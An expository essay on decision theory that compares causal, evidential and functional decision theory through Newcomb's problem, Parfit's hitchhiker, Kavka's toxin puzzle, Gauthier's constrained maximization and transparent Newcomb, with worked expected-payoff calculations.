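# Decision problems where a smarter agent with a flawed decision rule still loses

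## Decision rules, predictors and what it means to lose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the act with the highest total. The two main versions of this rule, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), disagree about which probabilities to use. They give the same advice for most everyday choices, but their advice can differ when another party has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. In some of these problems, an agent with no false beliefs and no errors in its arithmetic can still end up predictably poorer than an agent that used a different rule.

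The predictor is the party that makes the forecast, and it can be fallible. Yudkowsky and Soares (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017) assume only that the predictor builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation, and bases its forecast on that.

### Beliefs, computing power and the rule

An agent's beliefs describe what is in front of it, who has tried to predict its behavior, and how accurate those predictors are. Its computing power limits how far it can work out the consequences of those beliefs. To act, the agent also needs a decision rule, a procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice.

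Many bad decisions come from false beliefs or limited computing power. A chess player might lose because they misremember how the knight moves, or because they can only see two moves ahead. To rule out both causes, we can consider an ideal reasoner, which has unlimited computing power and accurate beliefs, including beliefs about its own future choices. An ideal reasoner can still be uncertain, for example about what a closed box holds, but it assigns the right probabilities.

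The idealisation is fair to both rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the common principles of CDT are standards for ideal agents in ideal circumstances, and are too demanding for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar assumption when they compare rules. They reason that we learn little about an agent's skill at deciding if she thinks she is playing checkers when the game is chess.

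Philosophers disagree about the clause on the agent's own future choices. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that someone who is still making up her mind has no degrees of belief about what she will do. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, replied that a deliberating agent may legitimately assign such probabilities, though CDT doesn't require them. Joyce's position seems the better one for an ideal reasoner. An agent that knows which rule it follows and can run the calculation can work out the result, and it would be odd to call its beliefs accurate if they left that out.

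An EDT agent evaluates an act by asking how things probably stand if it performs that act. That question has no answer when the agent gives the act probability zero, so the ideal reasoner should be nearly, but not completely, certain of its own choice.

### The formulas

Write *a* for an act, *x* for whatever the agent has observed so far, and U for the payoff. E[U | …] is the average payoff, with each possible payoff weighted by its probability in light of whatever follows the bar. An agent that follows EDT picks the act that maximises

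E[U | A = *a*, O = *x*]

The sum measures how well off the agent would expect to be if it learned that it had done *a* after seeing *x*. The agent treats the act as evidence, just as it treats the observation, and picks the act that would be the best news.

An agent that follows CDT maximises something that looks almost the same:

E[U | do(A = *a*), O = *x*]

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and marks an intervention. The agent sets the act to *a* in its model of the world, recomputes the probability of everything the act causes, and leaves every other probability unchanged. Anything that happened before the choice therefore has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. Other versions of CDT include Robert Stalnaker's, which uses the probability that a state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act, and David Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses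 about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these versions make equivalent recommendations as long as a case meets their background assumptions.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. CDT and EDT agree here if studying is evidence of passing only because it helps to cause passing.

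The student could have talked herself out of studying with a faulty argument. Whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8), she is better off not having studied. Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better with the state of the world held fixed. The argument fails because dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts, and here the state, pass or fail, depends on whether she studies.

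CDT and EDT define this independence differently. Under CDT, a state is independent of an act if the act has no causal influence on it. Under EDT, the state must be equally probable given either act. A state can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first result doesn't cause the second.

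Yudkowsky and Soares propose a rival to both rules. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The formula, E[U | do(F(*x*) = *a*)], keeps Pearl's "do" but applies it to F(*x*), the output of the agent's procedure when it has observed *x*. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to. Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent and a good prediction of that agent in the same way, so an FDT agent that imagines choosing differently also imagines a different prediction. A procedure's output on a given input is a matter of logic, so asking what would follow from a different output is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 came to 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no accepted account of how to reason from such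 suppositions. Pearl explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for these logical dependencies. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this an epistemic problem, because no one can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. This does little harm in the standard puzzles, which stipulate the dependence, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted to use the rule elsewhere.

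### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that exposed the conflict. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks readers to imagine a being they are enormously confident can predict their choices. In the usual version, an agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made its forecast and left. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and put nothing there if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

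| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option the agent chooses, and dollar payoffs measure what the agent cares about.

An agent that follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast. It puts the chance that the million is there at 99% if it takes one box and 1% if it takes both.

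One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has the same two figures. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure when they work through EDT. The probability they use gives $990,000, the figure they print later for FDT.

An agent that follows CDT reasons that the money is already either in the box or not, and it assigns some probability *p* to the box being full. Its choice doesn't cause the forecast, so *p* is the same whichever act it chooses. Taking one box is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the agent takes both. This is also the dominance argument, since the bottom entry in each column of the table is $1,000 more than the top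 one.

An ideal reasoner that follows CDT knows that it does, can see that CDT leads to two boxes, and knows that the predictor can see this too, so its *p* is about 0.01. By its own calculation, it is choosing between about $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and it takes both. It doesn't expect to find the million, so it isn't surprised when the box is empty. It never compares $990,000 with $11,000, because its formula doesn't change the forecast when the act changes.

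An FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs "one box". This supposition also applies to the predictor's model of that procedure, so the box is 99% likely to be full. If the agent supposes that the output is "both boxes", the box is 99% likely to be empty. The averages are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box. This reasoning doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. FDT and EDT can disagree when an act and a state are only statistically related, as in the "smoking lesion" problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

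Whether EDT leads to one-boxing is less settled than the arithmetic suggests. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the forecast, so once the agent knows them, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. The probability of a full box is then the same for either act, and a follower of EDT takes both boxes. Paul Horwich objected that someone can know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Simon Huttegger, who develops this reconciliation of EDT and causal decision theory further, grants that the two may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

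Eells's argument has some force for an ideal reasoner, because such an agent knows itself very well. We can avoid the problem by stipulating that the 99% figure still holds after the agent has considered everything it knows before choosing. EDT then recommends taking one box. The stipulation is arguably hard to reconcile with so much self-knowledge, but without it the predictor problem doesn't distinguish the decision rules at all.

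One-boxing can have the higher average payoff even without near-perfect prediction. In the textbook's example, with a predictor that is right 95% of the time, one-boxers average £950,000 and two-boxers £51,000. The two averages are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, and above that one-boxing does better. The same structure appears in more ordinary cases. Suppose two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose also that one of them is 80% confident that her partner, who is much like her, will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is then 4 years if she confesses (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) and 2.4 years if she stays silent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8). A follower of EDT therefore stays silent. A follower of CDT confesses, because confessing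 shortens her own sentence whatever her partner does.

The best case for two-boxing, to my reader's likely discomfort, is a strong one.

If a friend could see into the opaque box and signal which choice would pay more, she would signal "both" whether the box was empty or full, because taking both boxes adds a thousand either way. The agent knows this advice before she gives it, and a follower of EDT ignores it. That is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks a good choice is one that a better-informed well-wisher would endorse.

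A one-boxer can answer that the dominance argument depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are labeled "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. These columns have the same probabilities (99% and 1%) whatever the agent does, which is the independence that EDT requires. But they aren't causally independent of the act, because the forecast has already been made, and switching from one box to two turns a right forecast into a wrong one or the reverse. The original table's columns are causally independent of the act, but their probabilities vary with it. Each side therefore has a table that meets its own standard, and dominance can't settle which standard to use. Yudkowsky and Soares make the more general point that every way of imagining alternative acts comes with its own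 notion of dominance.

Not every two-boxer relies on the causal dominance principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that it is false and offer counterexamples. They still take both boxes, because they think rational choice should aim at the option with the greatest actual value.

### Policy value

To compare rules across different problems we need a measure that doesn't presuppose any one of the formulas for choosing an act. A policy is a plan that lays down what the agent does for each thing it might observe. Its policy value is the average payoff it brings, computed before any observation and counting how predictors respond to it. With a single predictor,

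V(π) = Σ P(*f* | π) × U(*f*, π)

where π is the policy, the sum runs over the possible forecasts *f*, and U(*f*, π) is the average payoff when the predictor makes forecast *f* and the agent then acts as π lays down. To work it out, fix a policy, find how likely each forecast is for an agent with that policy, follow each forecast through to what the agent sees and does, and weight the payoffs.

In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so there are two simple policies, with values of $990,000 and $11,000. The difference between a policy and an act matters when the agent sees part of the outcome first. An act can then look excellent given the observation, even though it belongs to a policy that makes the observation rare.

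An agent loses, in this sense, when it ends up on average with a lower payoff than another available policy would have brought in the same problem. An agent that follows CDT loses Newcomb's problem by an average of $979,000 a round. About one in a hundred two-boxers wins $1,001,000, the largest prize in the game, and about one in a hundred one-boxers gets nothing. But a hundred two-boxers together take home about $1.1 million, compared with about $99 million for a hundred one-boxers.

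Policy value somewhat favours FDT, because it is very close to the formula MacDermott and colleagues give for FDT, in which the agent evaluates its whole decision rule without first updating on what it has seen. But before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent's policy can still causally affect that forecast, so a follower of CDT who heard about the game in time would rank the policies in the same order. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would eagerly bind herself to taking one box. Once the boxes are full or empty, the same agent, with the same goals, takes both.

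Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this counts against CDT. They argue that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the problem is fair because its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in it.

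## Parfit's hitchhiker: the promise to pay after the rescue

Followers of both EDT and CDT lose in Parfit's hitchhiker, whereas in Newcomb's problem followers of EDT usually end up rich and followers of CDT don't.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines his car breaking down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and, since he can't pay her on the spot, promises her a great reward later if she takes him home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't do it. The driver can see that he doesn't mean his promise, and she leaves him in the desert for the night. She would have driven him home if he had been the sort of person who keeps promises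 at his own expense.

Parfit argues that the traveller can't simply decide to keep the promise, however much good the decision would do him, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. To make the decision, the traveller would have to believe that he was no longer someone who is never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true.

Parfit was writing about the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. He wanted to show that someone can be worse off for being purely self-interested even if he never picks the worse of the acts open to him. He wasn't writing about decision rules or predictors. His passage includes no probabilities, and the stake is one uncomfortable night.

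### The version with numbers

Later versions raise the stakes. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is close to dying of thirst, both parties are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions and can tell from them whether someone is honest. Ekman doesn't want to bother with small claims court, so he asks whether the traveller can honestly say that he will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine in town. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the $1,000 payment, value the rescue at $1,000,000, and give the driver 99% accuracy at detecting lies.

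Suppose for now that the driver predicts whether the agent will pay, offers a ride only if she expects payment, and is right 99% of the time for both payers and non-payers. Staying in the desert has a value of zero.

Once safely in town, an agent who follows CDT compares what paying and refusing to pay would each bring about from then on. Neither act can undo the rescue.

Pay: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000

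Refuse: $1,000,000

So it refuses. A follower of EDT asks which act would be better news. In Newcomb's problem, that question led to one-boxing because the choice was evidence about a box the agent couldn't see into. Here the agent is already in town, so it knows the driver must have expected payment. Paying would give it no more evidence about whether it got the ride, and it would lose $1,000. It therefore gets the same two figures and refuses too.

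*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) includes a causal diagram of the situation. In the diagram, the agent's disposition influences both the driver's forecast and the agent's final choice about whether to pay. The forecast may also influence the choice, since the agent sees its result. The payment does not influence the forecast, so an agent that imagines changing only the payment leaves the forecast as it was.

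An FDT agent imagines changing what its procedure outputs in town, and the driver's forecast along with it. It doesn't first take for granted that it will get there, so it compares the average payoffs of the two policies:

Pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

It goes to the cash machine and pays, even though it is already safe.

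An ideal reasoner that follows CDT or EDT can work out all of this in the desert, before the car stops. If the driver asks whether it will pay, a yes would be a lie, and she almost always drives off. The agent hasn't misjudged anything. It can see that payers do better, and it would gladly bind itself to pay if it could. But it chooses whether to pay once it is in town, and by then its rule favours keeping the money.

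Refusing costs it $979,010 on average. The driver mistakenly rescues a few refusers, and each ends up $1,000 ahead of a rescued payer. If equal numbers of payers and refusers pass through the desert, one refuser will reach town for every ninety-nine payers.

### How accurate the driver has to be

Write *q* for the driver's accuracy. Paying is the better policy when

*q* × $999,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

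which rearranges to *q* > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. A driver who does barely better than a coin toss is enough. The figure in Newcomb's problem was 50.05%. The small difference arises because a one-boxer gives up the extra $1,000 every time, while a hitchhiker who is willing to pay gives it up only if the driver takes her.

The threshold is this low because the rescue is worth a thousand times the fare. In general, if the rescue is worth *R* and the fare is *c*, the driver's accuracy must exceed *R* / (2*R* − *c*) for it to be worth being a payer. That threshold is 66.7% for a fare of $500,000 and 90.9% for a fare of $900,000. It approaches 100% as the fare approaches the value of the rescue.

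*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses a driver who is right 70% of the time instead of 99%. With the payoffs above, payers would average $699,300 and refusers $300,000. A CDT agent refuses at any accuracy, because it doesn't consider *q* when it compares its options in town.

The driver may not err equally often in both directions, in which case a single accuracy figure can't describe her. If she picks up a fraction *p* of payers and a fraction *r* of refusers, paying is the better policy whenever *p* / *r* is greater than *R* / (*R* − *c*), which is about 1.001 here. A very nervous driver might pick up only 2% of payers and 1% of refusers. Almost everyone would die, but paying would still be the better policy, since payers would average $19,980 and refusers $10,000.

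### Detecting a lie and forecasting conduct

The driver discussed so far predicts what the agent will do. Parfit's driver, like Ekman, instead tries to tell whether the traveller means his promise when he makes it. A traveller can sincerely promise to pay and still be wrong about whether he will.

Suppose every traveller says "I will pay", and each kind of driver is right 99% of the time about what she judges. The average payoffs are then as follows.

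| What the traveller expects to do, and would do in town | Driver who detects insincerity | Driver who forecasts conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to pay, and would pay | $989,010 | $989,010 |
| Expects to pay, but would refuse | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Expects to refuse, and would refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expects to refuse, but would pay | $9,990 | $989,010 |

The traveller who gets the highest figure is wrong about himself. He might follow CDT but never have thought about what he will do in town. He promises in good faith and the driver believes him, but when they arrive he works out that paying would gain him nothing, so he keeps his money. Another follower of CDT who has thought it through gets $10,000, which is $980,000 less on average, although the two differ only in how well they know themselves.

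This result is odd because we normally expect more accurate beliefs to help, or at worst to make no difference. It depends entirely on the kind of driver. If the driver predicts what the traveller will actually do, the mistaken traveller's sincere promise won't get him rescued.

Parfit stipulates that his traveller knows what he is like, which rules out a sincere promise that he later breaks. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their driver as a lie detector but later describe her as someone who "predicts that the agent will pay". The change doesn't affect their argument, because they assume agents clever enough to foresee their own behavior in town, and such agents keep the promises they make sincerely. It matters a great deal for less self-aware agents, who could pass a lie detector and then fail to pay. A driver who predicts behavior seems to provide the better test of a decision rule, since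 a lie detector also rewards the agent's belief about what it will do. But the lie detector is probably closer to how people decide whom to trust.

### Why the agent can't just make up its mind

A traveller who badly wants the ride might hope to form a sincere intention to pay by force of will. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) explains why this is difficult. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning, hours before you are due to drink. You can then change your mind, not drink the toxin, and still keep the money.

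Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But you don't intend to drink if you plan to change your mind after midnight. And you can foresee that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, whether or not the money has arrived.

Kavka rules out the obvious ways to make yourself intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids you to hire a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink, to sign your assets over to a political party you hate if you don't drink, to see a hypnotist, or to arrange to forget the relevant facts. Kavka also blocks the one-boxer's reasoning. A private investigator finds either that you are the first person to get the offer or that past winners drank less often than past losers, so drinking isn't a sign that you have won. All you can do is grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink it.

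Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act and rest on reasons for acting. The million is an excellent reason to intend to drink, but it is not a reason to drink. He compares this to being offered money to believe that the earth is flat, which gives you a motive for believing it but no evidence. The traveller in the desert has the same problem, because the ride gives him a strong reason to intend to pay but no selfish reason to pay once he has had it.

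According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention.

The puzzle remains even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, supposes that the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and that the scanner passes 90% of true statements and catches 80% of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. Someone who falsely claims to intend it can expect 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. If the illness is mild enough, intending to drink has the higher expected payoff even when the scanner is only slightly better than chance. Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70% to 80%, though he warns that it is hard to determine. Even so, he rejects the option with the higher expected payoff,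 because a rational person who knows she won't drink can't adopt it.

He uses a golf analogy. The follow-through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who knows that an injury will stop her from following through can't swing properly in the first place.

### Parfit: rational to become, irrational to do

None of this shows whether it is rational to pay once in town. Parfit thinks it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will act irrationally.

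Parfit's main example, which he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery after the strategist Thomas Schelling, concerns a man who breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. If the owner gives in, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, so that nobody can describe his car. The owner has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and he drinks it. When the robber threatens the children, the owner says that he loves them and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner asks for more. Threats no longer work on the owner, so the robber can only run. Parfit argues that taking the drug was rational, although what the owner does under its influence is still crazy, and he calls this "rational irrationality".

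Under the Self-interest Theory, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can. Paying in town will then be irrational by the theory's standard, but he will be much better off overall. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory, because the theory requires the traveller to change. If he could change and doesn't, the result is no more a fault in the theory than a patient's death is the fault of a doctor whose advice to move to a healthier climate he ignored.

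Parfit considers whether people could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that keeping costly promises is rational. Hypnotists might have to give them this belief and then make them forget the treatment, since it is hard to go on believing something you remember adopting only because it was useful. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the new belief is false, and an ideal reasoner that adopted it would no longer be ideal. To become trustworthy and remain an ideal reasoner, it would have to change its motives without changing its beliefs.

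### Gauthier: rational to do as well

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to show that self-interested people have reason to act morally, wanted to avoid this split between disposition and act. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that a rational agent chooses the dispositions that serve it best, and that acts which come from those dispositions are rational. His "constrained maximizer" keeps a mutually beneficial agreement even when breaking it would benefit him more. A "straightforward maximizer" would break it, so people who can predict this exclude him from such agreements.

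It would be better still to look trustworthy while being ready to cheat. Gauthier answered that people are translucent, meaning that others can see their dispositions imperfectly but often enough to make deceit a bad bet. Translucency plays the same role as the driver's accuracy, so the threshold formula gives a rough idea of how translucent people must be for his argument to work. If the benefit of cooperating is a thousand times the sacrifice, others need to judge only slightly better than chance. If it is only twice the sacrifice, they have to judge correctly more than two times in three, which is a much stronger assumption about how well neighbors or business partners can read each other.

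*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours in two weeks, and each of us does better if we harvest together than alone. You will help me if you expect me to help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, I don't care about you, and once my crops are in, helping you would take work and gain me nothing. If I follow CDT, I can't sincerely assure you that I will help. You are a good judge of sincerity, so we both harvest alone.

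Gauthier argues that I would do best if I gave you a sincere assurance and later broke it. This can happen, but I can't plan it, because an assurance I plan to break isn't sincere. The best plan I can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and Gauthier concludes that this is a good enough reason to help you when the time comes. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it makes possible, including the help I get because you can see that I deliberate that way.

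He applies the same reasoning to the toxin and drinks it. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". To those who find this absurd, he points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight in the morning, if that would get you the million. Making up your mind to drink it gets you the million without the bad night.

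Gauthier holds that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than you would have been without making it. The hitchhiker's promise meets this condition, because keeping it leaves the hitchhiker with $999,000 rather than nothing. Most threats don't meet it, because carrying out a threat that hasn't worked leaves you worse off than if you had never made it.

This condition can leave an agent worse off. In one of Gauthier's variations, our joint harvest is worth 8 to me with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance would be worth 6.4 to me on average. But if I turn out to be unlucky, keeping it would leave me worse off than if I had never given it, so by Gauthier's condition I shouldn't keep it. You can see that my help is conditional, which makes joining me worth 8 to you on average. You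 can get 9 by not joining me, so you stay at home and I end up with 5. An agent that reasons this way loses too, though by much less than the traveller who dies in the desert. Gauthier partly solves this problem by letting agents commit themselves to general policies, whose benefits can outweigh a bad outcome in one instance. He concedes that no account of reasons will make an agent's actions look best from every point in time.

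### The reply that payment buys nothing

Defenders of CDT can accept all the arithmetic so far and agree that anyone in the desert should want to be a payer. They deny only that the payer chooses well in town, because by then the ride is over and the $1,000 buys nothing.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives a careful version of this reply, though he isn't defending CDT as such. The traveller gets home because he is disposed to pay, or intends to. The payment comes later, and Parfit treats such acts as "merely the unwelcome side-effects" of having the disposition. He also points out that being trustworthy benefits us while we are negotiating, but that when a promise comes due that we could secretly break, it would be better to lose the disposition just long enough to break it.

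Parfit then tests Gauthier's earlier view with a new version of the robbery. Suppose the robber sees the father swallow the drug and knows what it does, so the father doesn't need to do anything crazy to convince him. The father burns his manuscripts and beats his children anyway. These acts do no good, but they come from a disposition that was worth having, so on Gauthier's earlier view they are rational. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and it looks like a serious problem for the claim that any act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition. *Assure and Threaten* is arguably less vulnerable to this objection, because there Gauthier asks whether an act fits a commitment that the agent benefited from making, and the father never committed himself to burning anything.

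We would be better off believing Gauthier's theory, but that doesn't support it either. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that no act is rational unless the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. People would benefit from this belief even though it is false.

Describing payment as a side-effect fits some drivers better than others. If the driver detects insincerity, the intention to pay is enough to get a ride, and the table includes a traveller who meant to pay, didn't, and came out ahead. If she predicts what the traveller will do, she is watching for people who sincerely intend to pay but will change their minds at the cash machine, and the only refusers who get a ride are those she misjudges. It is then harder to treat the payment as a side-effect, since being a payer consists in paying. A defender of CDT can still correctly say that this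 particular payment causes nothing good. The disagreement is over whether only the consequences of this one act should count.

Yudkowsky and Soares name Gauthier among those who explored similar ideas before FDT, and the two approaches agree in the standard hitchhiker case. They seem to differ if the driver says nothing and the traveller makes no promise. Suppose she predicts from his face that he will pay, lets him in, and he learns in town that she expected $1,000. Gauthier's argument about keeping assurances gives him no obvious reason to pay, since he gave none. An FDT agent that understands what happened still pays, because the driver's forecast depended on what its decision procedure would do.

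### If the agent cares about keeping its word

The $1,000 is supposed to stand for everything the agent loses by paying, including any effect on its conscience or reputation. Many readers will feel that they would pay because the driver saved their life and they promised, but giving those reasons extra weight changes the problem. If keeping a promise is worth more than $1,000 to the agent, paying leaves it better off in town. A follower of CDT or EDT then pays, can honestly say so in the desert, and gets the ride, so the case no longer distinguishes the rules.

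A traveller who follows CDT and cares about keeping his word will still refuse to pay after the rescue if the fare exceeds the value he places on keeping it. If he values a kept promise at $300, paying a $1,000 fare is a net loss of $700. The driver can also bring the problem back by charging more. A traveller who values his honesty at $5,000 will pay a $1,000 fare but not a $20,000 one. A driver who can tell this and wants $20,000 will leave him in the desert, even though the traveller values his life at far more than that.

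So the common intuition that one should pay is weak evidence for FDT, since it may come from gratitude or a sense of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that the moral overtones sway people. They note that some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which has the same structure but no rescuer to be grateful to.

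## Transparent Newcomb: choosing after seeing what was predicted

Transparent Newcomb is the same as Newcomb's problem, except that the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. An agent that sees the million knows what the predictor forecast and can still take both boxes.

### What the predictor has to forecast

In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor puts the million in the box if and only if she predicts the agent will leave the $1,000 behind if it sees that both boxes are full. They credit the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). MacDermott and colleagues credit the transparent boxes to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper also helped to found CDT, and cite Drescher for the more exact rule about what the predictor forecasts.

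The exact rule avoids a contradiction that could arise if the predictor simply forecast whether the agent will take one box or two. An agent could decide to take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it isn't. This agent would do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecast, so nobody could predict its choice with 99% accuracy. According to MacDermott and colleagues, versions of the problem by Gauthier and by Frank Arntzenius allow this contradiction, and Christopher Meacham avoids it by banning such policies.

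Drescher's rule needs no ban, because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrary agent would then take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

### Four policies

The agent sees either the million or an empty box and has two options in each case, so there are four simple policies. Their average payoffs with a predictor who is right 99% of the time are as follows.

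| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The two that matter most are the best policy and the policy of always taking both:

Best policy: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

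Always both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

MacDermott and colleagues give the same totals. Yudkowsky and Soares misprint part of the second sum, but their method also leads to $11,000.

### Why EDT changes its advice

Suppose the agent sees the million. Taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,001,000, so a follower of CDT takes both. A follower of EDT does too, although it takes only one when the box is opaque.

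According to MacDermott and colleagues, the agent's act in the opaque problem is evidence about its decision rule, which is evidence about the forecast, which is evidence about the money. An agent that can see the money has no use for this evidence. Like the traveller who has reached town, it has already updated on what it sees, so it only has to compare getting an extra $1,000 with not getting it.

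The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves the box empty 99 times in 100, and the agent takes the $1,000.

An FDT agent instead uses the sight of the million to identify which output it is choosing, the one for "full box", but doesn't rule out the possibility that the box is empty. If it supposes that its procedure outputs "take both" for a full box, it also supposes that the predictor foresaw this, so the box would probably be empty. It compares about $990,000 for taking one box with about $11,000 for taking both, and leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this may look strange, and that most people think the rational choice is to take both.

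MacDermott and colleagues show that an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 here because it doesn't update, not because it takes logical dependence into account. An agent with an ordinary causal view of the world would also leave the $1,000 if it chose its decision rule without updating, while an agent that reasoned about logical dependence but did update would take both boxes. So someone can reject everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the logic of decision procedures and still one-box here. An agent that first updates on seeing the million and then picks the best policy will pick one that takes both boxes, so choosing a policy isn't enough by itself to make an agent leave the $1,000.

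### Paying not to look

Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT on the grounds that its followers would pay for a blindfold, although economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. A blindfolded follower of EDT faces the opaque problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. It averages only $11,000 when it can see, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000.

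| Rule | Average payoff blindfolded | Average payoff with eyes open | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 | $10 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it can see inside them, so it gains nothing from looking. An FDT agent gains slightly, because one time in a hundred the box is empty and the agent can take the $1,000 instead.

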